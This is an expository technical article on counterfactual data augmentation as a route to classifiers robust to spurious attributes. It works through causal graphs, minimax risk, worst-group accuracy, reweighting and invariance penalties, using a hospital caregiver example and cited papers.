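# Counterfactual data augmentation as approximate robustness to interventions on spurious attributes

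## What is a spurious attribute, and what would it mean to intervene on one?

Counterfactual data augmentation is a way of training classifiers, which are models that assign labels to inputs such as texts or photographs. People or generative models edit copies of the training examples, and these are added to the training set. The aim is a classifier that does not depend on properties of the input that merely happen to accompany the label in the training data. How much protection this gives depends on what can change between the training data and the data the classifier is later used on.

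*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) uses hospital caregivers' notes as its main example. Hospitals tend to direct patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, and caregivers write differently. For example, one might include blood pressure readings in every note while another rarely does. A model that learns to predict diagnoses from one hospital's notes can therefore rely on the writer's style instead of the patient's condition. Its predictions then fail at a hospital that assigns patients differently, because style no longer correlates with diagnosis in the same way.

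Ordinary training can lead a model to rely on a spurious attribute. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model with the lowest average error on the training examples, so it favours any cue that lowers that error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two equally common diagnoses and two caregivers. The medical content of a note, taken alone, points to the right diagnosis 80% of the time. Each caregiver sees 90% of the patients with one of the diagnoses, so the style of the note points to the right diagnosis 90% of the time. If the two cues err independently, style is more likely to be right whenever they disagree, so the rule with the fewest training errors follows style and ignores content. That rule is 90% accurate on the training data but only 10% accurate in a hospital where the caregivers' assignments are reversed.

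More data from the same hospital would not help, because the style is the better predictor there. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) shows more generally that a model can have the lowest possible average error on its own distribution, and be nearly perfect there, yet still fail on a related one. This can happen even when the content is unambiguous. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) uses the word "shortcut" for a cue that is easy to represent and predictive in training but unstable elsewhere. It notes that image classifiers can rely on the background even where the object in the foreground would be enough for the best possible predictions.

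A **spurious attribute** is a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it, so the correlation can change in other settings. A **core feature**, which some papers call a causal or robust feature, is a property whose relation to the label stays the same across the settings considered. Both predict the label, so statistics alone cannot distinguish them. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, therefore use a causal test, under which a factor is spurious if changing it would not affect whether the label applies. For example, the label "seagull" still applies to a photograph of a seagull away from the beach. The test leaves room for judgement. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, note that using a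 film's genre to predict its rating may or may not be reasonable, depending on the application.

### The causal graph and what an intervention changes

Feder and colleagues draw the clinical case as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The label Y is the patient's condition, and the input X is the note. The core feature S is everything in the note that bears on the condition and does not depend on the writer's habits. The spurious attribute C is the caregiver. The condition shapes the medical content (Y → S), and the content and the caregiver together produce the text (S → X and C → X). Only a dashed line joins Y and C, because neither causes the other.

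Veitch and colleagues describe two ways such a dashed line can arise. The first is a common cause. If people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothing, the type of product links a review's tone to the votes it receives. The second is selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least a hundred reviews, and horror films get that many only when they are excellent, genre will predict the score within the dataset even if it doesn't elsewhere. The clinical graph covers tasks where the label causes the text. Veitch and colleagues also treat tasks where the text causes the label, as when readers decide whether a review was helpful, and show that the two kinds of task need different training penalties.

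An **intervention** sets a variable from outside and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) uses Judea Pearl's example of a farmer who wants to know how a lawn sprinkler affects the slipperiness of the pavement. If the farmer looks up the days on which the sprinkler ran for ten minutes, those days cluster in particular seasons, and the season also affects the rain. If the farmer instead runs the sprinkler for ten minutes whatever the season, this removes the arrow from season to sprinkler in the causal graph and leaves the rest unchanged. The conditional probability p(s | d) describes the days the farmer looked up, and p(s | do(d)) describes what happens when the farmer acts. Fixing a variable at one value is a hard intervention. A soft intervention changes the rule that sets the variable but still lets it depend on other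 variables.

In the hospital, sending every patient to the same caregiver would be a hard intervention on C. A new rota is a soft one: it replaces the old probabilities of seeing each caregiver, given the condition, with new ones, Q(C | Y). Feder and colleagues collect every distribution that some rota could produce:

𝒫 = { P(X | S, C) · P(S | Y) · P(Y) · Q(C | Y), for every possible Q }

The first three factors stay fixed: caregivers keep their writing habits, diseases present in the same way, and each disease stays as common as before. Makar and colleagues use the same construction for images. Q can make the association between caregiver and condition arbitrarily strong or reverse it, but the construction excludes other kinds of change. An epidemic changes P(Y), new record-keeping software changes P(X | S, C), and C has no value for a caregiver who wrote none of the training notes. A move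 to another hospital may well involve all three.

### Risk, worst-case risk and the minimax classifier

The **risk** of a classifier h on a distribution P is its expected loss there. With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate:

R(h, P) = E[ loss(h(X), Y) ], for X and Y drawn from P

The **worst-case risk** is the highest risk over a stated set of distributions, here those that interventions on the spurious attribute can produce:

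W(h) = max over P in 𝒫 of R(h, P)

The **minimax classifier** is the one whose worst-case risk is lowest:

h(minimax) = the h that minimises W(h)

In the invented hospital, the worst rota for the style-based rule sends every patient to the caregiver whose style suggests the wrong diagnosis, so the rule's worst-case risk is 100%. A rule that reads only the content is wrong 20% of the time under every rota. This second rule is the minimax classifier, though it gives up ten points of accuracy in the hospital that supplied the data. Feder and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions of their graph, training on accurate edited copies can lead to the minimax classifier. The next section covers the proof.

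Worst-case risk depends heavily on the set of distributions considered, and the maximum may fall on one that would never occur in practice. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets (2022)* gives a lab-testing example in which the worst case has healthy patients always tested and sick patients never tested. A rota that sends every patient to the misleading caregiver is no more likely. A low worst-case risk guarantees low risk under every rota a hospital would adopt, but a classifier with a high worst-case risk may still perform quite well under all of them.

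### Counterfactual examples and two kinds of edit

An intervention describes what would happen to a population, while a counterfactual concerns a single case that has already occurred. The **counterfactual example** x(c) is the note that caregiver c would have written about the same patient on the same occasion, all else unchanged. Only the note that the actual caregiver wrote exists, so the generator, which may be a person, a rule or a model, has to estimate the others.

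A **label-preserving edit** changes the spurious attribute and keeps the label. For example, rewriting a discharge summary in another caregiver's style doesn't change the patient's diagnosis. Swapping gendered words is a simpler case. Kaushik and colleagues cite work from 2018 that changed "he" to "she" in "the doctor ran because he is late". If the dataset has a version of each note in every caregiver's style, each diagnosis occurs equally often in every style, so style no longer predicts the diagnosis.

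A **label-flipping edit** changes core features until another label applies and keeps the rest of the text the same. Kaushik and colleagues hired crowd workers to edit film reviews so that the opposite sentiment applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One review described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. The editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8, but left "sports movie" alone, so the genre now appears once with a negative label and once with a positive one. Simple classifiers trained on the original reviews had given weight to words such as "horror" and "romantic", but in the combined data these words no longer predicted sentiment. The editors did not have to identify genre as a problem, or even notice it.

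### Three measures of robustness

Nobody can test a classifier on every distribution in 𝒫, so experiments report something more modest.

**Out-of-domain accuracy** is accuracy on data from a source other than the training source. Kaushik and colleagues, for example, trained on film reviews and tested on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. The test uses real data and needs no list of spurious attributes. But the result is an average over the shifts that someone chose, and that choice can change which model looks better. Suppose the style-based rule is tested at three new hospitals where style matches diagnosis for 95%, 85% and 80% of patients. It averages about 87% accuracy and beats the content-based rule, which stays at 80%, even though the style-based rule's worst-case risk is still 100%.

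Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) argue in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that when evaluators cannot say how their datasets differ, or the datasets are too alike, the results support only limited conclusions about a new setting. ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label, illustrates this. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports standard methods that do well where the correlation is +90% or +80% and badly where it is −90%. An evaluator who tested only on the positively correlated domains would have missed this failure.

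The same problem may affect widely used benchmarks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, reran specialised methods for out-of-domain prediction under equal conditions on seven datasets and found that careful empirical risk minimisation did as well as any of them. This could mean that spurious attributes do little harm in practice, or, as *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues, that most of the leading datasets cannot reveal a model's reliance on a spurious correlation because they do not shift it in a way that hurts the model. Averaging can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* describes coherent subsets of well-known test sets on which higher in-distribution accuracy no longer goes with higher out-of-distribution accuracy.

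The gap narrows when experimenters deliberately vary the link between the attribute and the label. Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers on Amazon reviews in which sentiment matched the helpfulness label 30% of the time, then raised the match step by step in the test sets. The classifier with no protection against this shift got steadily worse, and at 80% it was worse than chance. Such a sweep properly measures how much a classifier depends on one attribute, but the experimenters must know in advance which attribute to vary.

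**Worst-group accuracy** splits the test data into groups by label and spurious attribute and reports the lowest accuracy among them. In the hospital there are four groups, one for each pairing of diagnosis and caregiver. The measure has a direct tie to worst-case risk, which follows from the definition of 𝒫. Changing the rota changes how many patients fall into each group, but the notes within a group keep the same distribution, and so does the classifier's error on them. The worst a rota can do is move all the patients with a given diagnosis to the caregiver for whom the classifier errs most:

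W(h) = sum over labels y of P(Y = y) × (highest error among the groups with label y)

This sum is at most the error of the worst group, so a worst-group accuracy of 75% guarantees a worst-case risk of at most 25% over 𝒫, apart from sampling error. The style-based rule has 0% accuracy on two of the four groups, and the content-based rule has 80% accuracy on all four.

The guarantee covers only the attribute that defines the groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification (2026)* computes the measure over "pre-defined subgroups" on benchmarks where the spurious attribute is already known, such as the background of a bird photograph or the colour of a digit. A classifier can do well in every one of those groups and still rely on a feature no one recorded. Small groups make the estimate noisy, and some groups may be missing altogether. *Invariance Pair Guidance (2025)* points out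 that under a perfect spurious correlation the training data contain no examples of certain pairings, and test data from the same source would lack them too. Subbaswamy and colleagues give a clinical example. Evaluators can reweight the events in a dataset, but data from an emergency department cannot establish how a model would perform in intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department.

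The **rate of changed predictions** is how often a classifier's answer changes when only the attribute is edited. Veitch and colleagues call a classifier counterfactually invariant if its answer never changes, meaning that h(X(c)) = h(X(c′)) for all values c and c′ of the attribute. This rate is also linked to worst-case risk. If at most 2% of answers change for every label and every pair of attribute values, the error rate cannot vary by more than two percentage points across 𝒫, so accuracy in the training hospital is a fair guide to accuracy under any rota.

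That inference requires edits that match the true counterfactuals, and only artificial attributes guarantee a match. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues added a meaningless suffix to the words "the" and "a" in product reviews. The suffix correlated with the label, and switching it produced the exact counterfactual. The best version of their training penalty reduced the rate of predictions that changed with the suffix to 1.4%. For natural text, they swapped positive and negative adjectives using a fixed list, which captures only part of how sentiment affects a review.

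*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this type on medical triage. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to alter the patient's gender or the tone of the description, then asked five language models and ten physicians whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the unedited cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. When the description became more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about ten points. The rewriting might have altered the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. On those cases, the physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 points on average across all the edits, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. The researchers acknowledge that an unchanged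 yes-or-no recommendation does not prove the two versions clinically equivalent. Accuracy loss can also understate how many answers changed, because new correct answers offset new errors.

A model's predictions can be stable under editing and still be wrong. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, was among the most stable of the five models under editing but had the lowest accuracy before it. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input never changes a prediction. Veitch and colleagues produced such classifiers by setting their penalty too high in a task on how two sentences relate, and the worst-group accuracy was 0%.

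## When does training on edited copies give the lowest worst-case risk?

In the invented hospital, the minimax classifier uses only the medical content of a note. We can't just remove style from a neural network's input, because the same words carry both style and content. Feder and colleagues prove that training on edited copies still produces this classifier if the edits are exact, the data are unlimited and the causal graph is correct.

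### The formal claim

Suppose the training set holds N notes by K caregivers. For note i, with diagnosis yᵢ, the generator supplies a version xᵢ(c) in the style of each caregiver c. Where c is the actual author, the original note stays as it is. The **augmented risk** of a classifier h is its average loss over all N × K versions:

R_aug(h) = (1/NK) · Σᵢ Σ_c loss(h(xᵢ(c)), yᵢ)

The **balanced distribution**, P_bal, is the member of 𝒫 whose rota does not depend on the diagnosis and gives every caregiver an equal share of the patients, so Q(C = c | Y) = 1/K. The claim also requires a function e that recovers the core feature from the note, S = e(X).

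Lemma 1 in the paper by Feder and colleagues has three parts. The classifier with the lowest error rate on P_bal is

h*(x) = the label y with the highest P(Y = y | S = e(x))

The error rate of h* is the same on every distribution in 𝒫. And no classifier has a lower worst-case risk over 𝒫.

### The proof

As the number of notes grows, the augmented risk approaches (1/K) · Σ_c E[loss(h(X(c)), Y)]. Consider the term for one caregiver c. Handing a patient to c changes the note but leaves the illness alone. So X(c) and Y have the same joint distribution as the notes and diagnoses in a hospital that sends every patient to c, which is the hard intervention do(C = c). The balanced distribution is an equal mixture of K such hospitals. Hence

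R_aug(h) = (1/K) · Σ_c R(h, P_do(C=c)) = R(h, P_bal)

Now take the hospital where c writes every note, and look for the classifier with the lowest error there. Style is constant in this hospital, so it gives no help, and whatever the note reveals about the illness it reveals through S. Because e recovers S from the note,

P(Y | X = x, do(C = c)) = P(Y | S = e(x))

By Bayes' rule, the right-hand side depends only on P(S | Y) and P(Y), which are the same under every rota. So h* is best in all K hospitals, and therefore in their mixture. If the content fits two diagnoses equally well, h* has to break the tie the same way in every style.

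h* uses only S, so its error rate depends only on the joint distribution of S and Y. That distribution, P(S | Y) · P(Y), is the same in every member of 𝒫, so h* has the same error rate under all of them.

It remains to compare h* with any other classifier h:

W(h) ≥ R(h, P_bal) ≥ R(h*, P_bal) = W(h*)

The first inequality holds because W is a maximum over a set of rotas that includes the balanced one. The second holds because h* has the lowest error on the balanced distribution. The equality holds because the error of h* is the same under every rota. So h* is a minimax classifier. The argument also works for the logistic loss that neural networks usually minimise, with the predicted probability P(Y | S) in place of the predicted label.

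Feder and colleagues credit the core of this result to Makar and colleagues, who proved it for a binary label and a binary attribute. In Makar and colleagues' version of the balanced distribution, each attribute value keeps its training frequency. They show that the best classifier on that distribution uses only the core feature and has the lowest risk among all classifiers whose risk is constant over 𝒫. They obtain the balanced distribution by weighting the training examples, whereas Feder and colleagues use edited copies.

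### A worked example

In this example, the label is binary and its two values are equally common. The core feature matches the label 80% of the time, the spurious attribute matches it 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. A classifier can determine both from the input. The first column of numbers below gives the expected counts for 1,000 training examples. The second gives the counts after the generator has produced two versions of each example, one with each attribute value.

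| Core feature | Attribute | Original 1,000 examples | 2,000 versions after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| matches the label | matches the label | 760 | 800 |
| matches the label | does not match | 40 | 800 |
| does not match | matches the label | 190 | 200 |
| does not match | does not match | 10 | 200 |

Only the middle two rows matter for the choice between the cues, because the cues disagree only in those rows. In the original data, the attribute is right in 190 of those cases and the core feature is right in 40, so the rule with the lowest training error always follows the attribute. This rule errs on 5% of the training data, but its error rises to 100% if the attribute always goes with the wrong label.

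When the core feature and the attribute disagree after editing, the core feature is right in 800 cases and the attribute in 200, so the best rule now follows the core feature. That rule errs on 20% of the 2,000 versions, and its error stays at 20% however the attribute is linked to the label. A rule that follows the attribute errs on half of the versions, because every example appears once with the value that matches its label and once with the other.

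The same edits can also help without retraining. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) take a language model trained on the original data, edit each new text to produce one version per attribute value, and average the model's predictions over these versions. On their graph, which is essentially the one above, each attribute value shifts the model's log-odds by a constant that does not depend on the text's content.

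In the example, suppose the core feature indicates label 1. An ideal model trained on the original data gives label 1 a probability of 98.7% if the attribute agrees and 17.4% if it disagrees. The correct probability given the core feature alone is 80%. A plain average of the two predictions gives 58%, which is on the correct side of one half but too close to it. Matton and colleagues prove that fixed weights such as these always rank inputs in the right order, although the probabilities are generally off. They also derive the weights that give the exact answer, which are proportional to how often each version's attribute value occurred in training alongside the same core content. Here the weights are 77% and 23%, and 0.77 × 98.7% + 0.23 × 17.4% = 80%.

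Those weights depend on the training distribution, which a user of a finished model rarely sees. Matton and colleagues estimate them from the language model's probabilities for the edited texts, and use equal weights when diagnostic checks suggest that the estimate is unreliable. They report that this method beat other test-time methods on two text classification benchmarks and six models, and often came close to fine-tuning on data in which the attribute was balanced.

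### What happens when an assumption fails

Replacing the whole note with e(x) in the proof relied on S being recoverable, but real notes leave things out. In an invented example, half the patients are ill, and each note either states or omits the decisive finding. Caregiver A omits it for 30% of ill patients and 31% of healthy ones, and caregiver B omits it for 31% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. Each note's style shows which caregiver wrote it.

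On the balanced distribution, the classifier with the lowest average error predicts "healthy" when A omits the finding and "ill" when B does. Its average error is 15%, but this rises to 30% under a rota that sends the ill to A and the healthy to B. A classifier that predicts "healthy" whenever the finding is missing has an average error of 15.25% and a worst-case risk of only 15.5%. Training on perfect edited copies would select the first classifier, which lowers the average error by a quarter of a percentage point but nearly doubles the worst-case risk.

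The edits must also cover every value of the attribute. If the generator writes in the style of only five caregivers, the augmented risk averages over five hospitals, and the guarantee holds only for rotas of those five caregivers. Training then doesn't constrain the classifier's predictions on notes by a sixth. With exact edits and unlimited data, the values don't need equal weight, because any mixture that includes all of them leads to the same h*.

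Makar and colleagues tested edits that do not change the spurious attribute. They trained a classifier to tell water birds from land birds in photographs where the background matched the bird 90% of the time. Random flips and rotations, a common form of augmentation, leave a lake behind a water bird, and training with them did not give the robustness the researchers wanted.

Full coverage can require a very large number of edited copies. MIMIC-III, the hospital database that Feder and colleagues used, holds over 2 million notes by about 3,500 professionals, so writing every note in every professional's style would produce about seven billion notes. They edited discharge summaries only for patients whom they could match with similar patients of another caregiver.

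Fixed label frequencies matter because even a classifier that ignores style can have a different error rate on each diagnosis. A classifier that misses 30% of ill patients and misdiagnoses 10% of healthy ones is wrong about 20% of patients when half are ill. When 90% are ill, it is wrong about 28%, regardless of the rota, and a different threshold might do better in that case. Veitch and colleagues restrict their guarantees to settings with the same P(Y) for this reason.

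Lemma 1 also assumes that the search covers all possible classifiers. A real model family might not contain h*, and a finite training set might not be enough to find it. Suppose the choice is between a classifier that never errs on A's notes but errs on 30% of B's, and another that errs on 16% of everyone's. The first has the lower augmented risk, 15% against 16%, but its worst-case risk is 30%.

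The risk calculation requires only that the edited notes and their labels have the same joint distribution as the notes caregiver c would have written and their labels. An occasional odd edit therefore does no harm, but systematic errors can break this match. Feder and colleagues describe a caregiver who usually sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the readings. A language model that imitates this caregiver from the notes alone may invent high readings for other patients, even though those readings reflect the caregiver's patients rather than a writing habit. The researchers therefore also give the model the patients' vital signs, medications and laboratory results. This assumes that, among patients with the same records, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to what each caregiver would write. A second lemma in the paper adds a penalty to the guarantee for any remaining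 distance between edited and real notes.

Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) argue in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* that human editors can also introduce a systematic gap, using an invented population of product reviewers. The task is to predict whether a review is helpful, and the reviewer's sentiment is the spurious attribute. Nine in ten reviewers use a positive tone for products they like and a negative tone for products they dislike. The rest are sarcastic, and use a positive tone for products they dislike and a neutral tone for products they like.

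A review in a positive tone has two possible counterfactuals. Had the sentiment been different, a straightforward author would have written a negative review and a sarcastic author a neutral one. An editor who assumes the more likely, straightforward author writes only the negative version. Unless a neutral version of the same review is already in the data, training does not prevent the classifier from treating neutral reviews differently. Mouli and colleagues prove that edits based on the most likely reading do not, in general, make a model invariant to the attribute. They suggest giving annotators several plausible readings of each text and having them edit it under each one.

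### What a low average can hide

The augmented risk is an average over K attribute values, and a classifier can concentrate its errors on one of them. With exact edits, and with err(y, c) for the error rate on patients with diagnosis y and caregiver c, the formula for worst-case risk from the previous section gives

W(h) = Σ_y P(y) · max_c err(y, c) ≤ Σ_y P(y) · Σ_c err(y, c) = K · R_aug(h)

Worst-case risk can be up to K times the augmented risk, because the largest of K error rates cannot exceed their sum. With ten caregivers, a classifier that misclassifies 40% of one caregiver's notes and none of the other caregivers' notes has an augmented risk of 4%. If that one caregiver wrote all the notes, the error rate would be 40%.

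Error rates per caregiver can understate the worst-case risk. Suppose the classifier errs on 40% of caregiver 3's ill patients and 40% of caregiver 7's healthy patients, and nowhere else. If half the patients are ill, each of these caregivers has an error rate of 20%, and the augmented risk is again 4%. But if all the ill patients go to caregiver 3 and all the healthy ones to caregiver 7, the error rate is still 40%. An evaluator therefore needs the error rate for every pairing of diagnosis and caregiver. Exact copies make these rates easier to estimate, since each test patient supplies a case for all K caregivers.

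If a classifier's augmented risk is close to the lowest possible, a tighter limit applies to interventions that fix the attribute at one value. Because h* is best in each single-caregiver hospital, a classifier whose augmented risk is ε above that of h* has an error rate at most K · ε above that of h* in any of those hospitals. In the 80%/95% example, an augmented risk of 21% therefore allows at most 22% error in any of them. The limit does not hold when the rota depends on the diagnosis. Suppose 40% of patients have findings that fit both diagnoses equally well, and the diagnosis is clear for the rest. A classifier that guesses "ill" for A's ambiguous patients and "healthy" for B's has the lowest possible augmented risk, 20%. If the hospital sends the healthy to A and the ill to B, the classifier's error rate doubles to 40%.

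With unequal weights, the worst-case risk can exceed the average risk by a larger factor. If the copies are weighted by how often each caregiver appears in training, as in the balanced distribution of Makar and colleagues, a caregiver who wrote 1% of the notes gets 1% of the weight in the average. The average error could then be 0.5% even if the error rate on that caregiver's notes is 50%.

### Reweighting instead of editing

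Reweighting reaches the balanced distribution without any edits. Each training example receives the weight

w(y, c) = P(y) · P(c) / P(y, c)

where all three probabilities come from the training data, and training then minimises the weighted average loss. Makar and colleagues show that this loss has the same expected value as the loss on their balanced distribution, so with unlimited data it also leads to h*. It needs a record of each example's attribute but no generator.

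Reweighting reduces the effective amount of data. In the 80%/95% case, an example whose attribute matches the label gets a weight of 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53, and one whose attribute does not match gets 0.25/0.025 = 10. Out of 1,000 examples, the 50 that do not match carry half the total weight. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the number of examples divided by the average squared weight. The average squared weight here is 0.95 × 0.53² + 0.05 × 10², or about 5.26, so the effective sample size is about 190, or 19% of the data. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, note that failures of reweighting are commonly attributed to small effective sample sizes.

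Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, connect this quantity to a guarantee. They measure the difference between a target distribution P and a training distribution Q by

d₂(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x)² / Q(x)

and show that it equals the average squared weight, here 5.26. For a classifier fixed in advance, the true risk then exceeds the weighted training risk by at most the following margin, with probability at least 1 − δ, where M is the largest weight:

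2M · log(1/δ) / (3N) + √(2 · d₂(P‖Q) · log(1/δ) / N)

Feder and colleagues use this bound to argue that editing needs less data than reweighting, by a factor of d₂. But their printed formula for d₂ swaps the two distributions, putting the training distribution squared in the numerator. In the example, that version gives 1.81, which would suggest an effective sample of 55%. Cortes and colleagues use the correct order for this purpose, as do Makar and colleagues. The extreme case where the attribute always matches the label confirms this, because the training data then contain no mismatched examples to weight up and reweighting is impossible. The correct divergence is infinite in that case, while the reversed one is only 2. The argument for editing is therefore stronger than the printed formula implies.

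With 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the margin is about 20 percentage points for reweighting and about 5.5 points for exact edits, using Feder and colleagues' formula √(log(1/δ)/N). The margin for exact edits depends on N, not N × K, because the copies of a note come from the same patient and add no medical information. Feder and colleagues describe the copies as representing knowledge about how the text responds to a change of caregiver.

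These margins are upper limits, so a method can do better. But Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. With a probability that does not shrink as the sample grows, some classifier in the family has a gap that increases with d₂. In a simulation they ran, the training points came from clusters with 0.3 times the spread of the target clusters, so the few outlying points received very large weights. The reweighted classifier's error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training points. Learning succeeded when the spread was 0.75 times that of the target.

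The error from reweighting disappears as data accumulate, provided that every pairing of label and attribute occurs, whereas poor edits leave an error that no amount of data removes. In a simulation by Feder and colleagues with eight attribute values and 600 training examples, reweighting became preferable only when the edits were badly distorted. When the correlation was strong and the training set was larger, up to about 2,000 examples, reweighting did better than the most distorted edits.

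### Counterfactual invariance and penalties on paired copies

A counterfactually invariant classifier gives the same answer to every version of an input, so its error rate for a given diagnosis is the same for every caregiver. Its worst-case risk therefore equals its augmented risk, and the factor K drops out.

Ordinary datasets don't contain the counterfactual version of each text, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that a counterfactually invariant classifier must satisfy and that can be checked on ordinary data. Where the label causes the text, as in the clinical graph, the classifier's output f(X) must be independent of the attribute Z among examples with the same label Y, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Where the text causes the label and a common cause links label and attribute, the output must be independent of the attribute overall, written f(X) ⊥ Z. The two conditions are generally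 incompatible, and enforcing the wrong one can discard useful information or fail to produce invariance. When the attribute is something like sex or race, the first condition corresponds to the fairness criterion called equalised odds and the second to demographic parity.

Neither condition guarantees counterfactual invariance. A classifier could give different answers to the two versions of many individual notes, yet produce the same mix of answers for each caregiver because the changes cancel. This could matter a great deal to the patients concerned, but it does not affect worst-case risk over 𝒫, because W(h) depends only on the error rate in each group, and f(X) ⊥ Z | Y makes those rates equal.

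Veitch and colleagues also prove that the counterfactually invariant classifier with the lowest training risk still has the lowest risk among invariant classifiers when the link between attribute and label changes. If the label causes the text, this requires only that the causal graph and the label frequencies stay the same. If the text causes the label, the part of the text that the attribute does not influence must also carry all of the text's information about the label once the attribute is known. If the attribute and label share a common cause as well, the effects of that cause and of the text on the label must be additive, because an interaction could make the text relate to the label differently in every setting.

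In practice, the training loss includes a penalty for any difference between the distributions of answers for the two attribute values. Makar and colleagues apply a similar penalty to the model's internal representation of the input and combine it with reweighting. They prove that if the representation's distributions for the two attribute values differ by at most τ on the balanced distribution, then under certain conditions, including that the representation determines the label, the risk on any distribution in 𝒫 is less than 2τ above the balanced risk. This bound has no factor of K, but the result covers only a binary attribute.

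Makar and colleagues tested reweighting combined with the penalty on chest X-rays, with patient sex as the spurious attribute. They removed healthy women from the training data so that 90% of the women in it had pneumonia and 90% of the men were healthy. They then tested on data without that link and measured how often the model scored a pneumonia case above a healthy one (the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance). Ordinary training reached 0.62, reweighting alone 0.69, and reweighting with the penalty 0.75. On test data with the original link, reweighting alone reached 0.86 and reweighting with the penalty 0.85, so adding the penalty reduced the drop from 0.17 to 0.10. The unweighted penalty that compares answers separately for each label, which suits this causal graph, scored 0.71 after the shift. Makar and colleagues suspect that it is hard to estimate on small batches. If a batch has 16 examples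 and one in ten is positive, the comparison for the positive label uses only about two examples.

Edited copies allow a more direct penalty, on differences between versions of the same example:

R_aug(h) + λ · (1/N) · Σᵢ variance over c of h(xᵢ(c))

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen proposed a penalty of this type for images. They group examples that share a label and an identity, such as photographs of one person, and penalise the variance of the predictions or the loss within each group. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

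The variance penalty can distinguish classifiers that have the same augmented risk but different worst-case risks. Suppose each note has ten versions, one per caregiver, and two classifiers both have an augmented risk of 4%. The first errs on all ten versions of 4% of the notes, so its worst-case risk is 4%. The second errs on 40% of the notes, but on only one version of each, and its worst-case risk is 40%. The variance of the errors across a note's versions is zero for the first classifier. For the second, it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on each affected note, which averages to 0.036 over all the notes.

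The penalty relies on the edits more heavily than the augmented risk does, because it requires agreement within each pair, whatever information a version has lost. In the hospital where caregivers sometimes omit the decisive finding, suppose A and B omit it for different patients. For some ill patients and some healthy ones, A's note states the finding and B's omits it. A classifier that must agree on every pair has to give A's clear notes about both groups the same answer as B's uninformative notes. The same holds with A and B exchanged. The classifier therefore gives everyone the same answer and errs on half the patients, although a classifier with a worst-case risk of 15.5% exists.

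## Does editing a text until its label changes give the same protection?

The proof in the previous section covers copies in which the caregiver changes and the diagnosis stays the same. Label-flipping edits would instead change the diagnosis and keep the caregiver the same. For example, crowd workers reversed the sentiment of film reviews for Kaushik and colleagues, but none of the rewritten reviews shows how the same opinion would read in a review of another genre. Training on such edits can still lead to the minimax classifier, because changing either the genre or the sentiment can break the correlation between them.

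### Why the attribute stops predicting the label

Suppose there are two labels, 0 and 1, and the combined training set holds each text twice: the original with its label y, and an edited copy with the label 1 − y. Both versions have the same attribute value c. The share of the combined set with label y and attribute value c is then

P_comb(y, c) = ½ · P(y, c) + ½ · P(1 − y, c) = ½ · P(c)

The last step holds because every text with value c has one of the two labels. If 80% of the horror reviews in the original data are negative, 80% of their edited copies are positive, so the combined set of horror reviews is half positive and half negative. The correlation cancels in the same way for every property that the editors leave unchanged.

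In the earlier worked example, the core feature matches the label 80% of the time and the attribute matches it 95% of the time. A label-flipping edit changes both the label and the core feature, so the core feature matches the new label wherever it matched the old one. The edit leaves the attribute unchanged, so the attribute matches the new label only where it did not match the old one.

| Core feature | Attribute | Original 1,000 examples | Edited 1,000 copies | Combined 2,000 |
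|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches the label | matches the label | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| matches the label | does not match | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| does not match | matches the label | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| does not match | does not match | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The attribute now matches the label in half of the examples, and the core feature still matches the label in 80%. Label-preserving edits gave the same four totals, so the best rule is again to follow the core feature.

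Plyler, Green and Chi (2022), in *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, describe the same effect using mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. In the example, editing reduces the attribute's mutual information with the label from 0.71 bits to zero and leaves the core feature's at 0.28 bits. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) notes that the reduction to zero requires perfect edits.

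It also requires each text to appear once with each label. Suppose editors turn the 500 positive examples into negative ones but leave the 500 negative examples unedited. Then 49% of the texts whose attribute suggests a positive label are positive, compared with 5% of the rest, so the attribute still predicts the label. A task with three labels needs two edits per text. Kaushik and colleagues collected both edits for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

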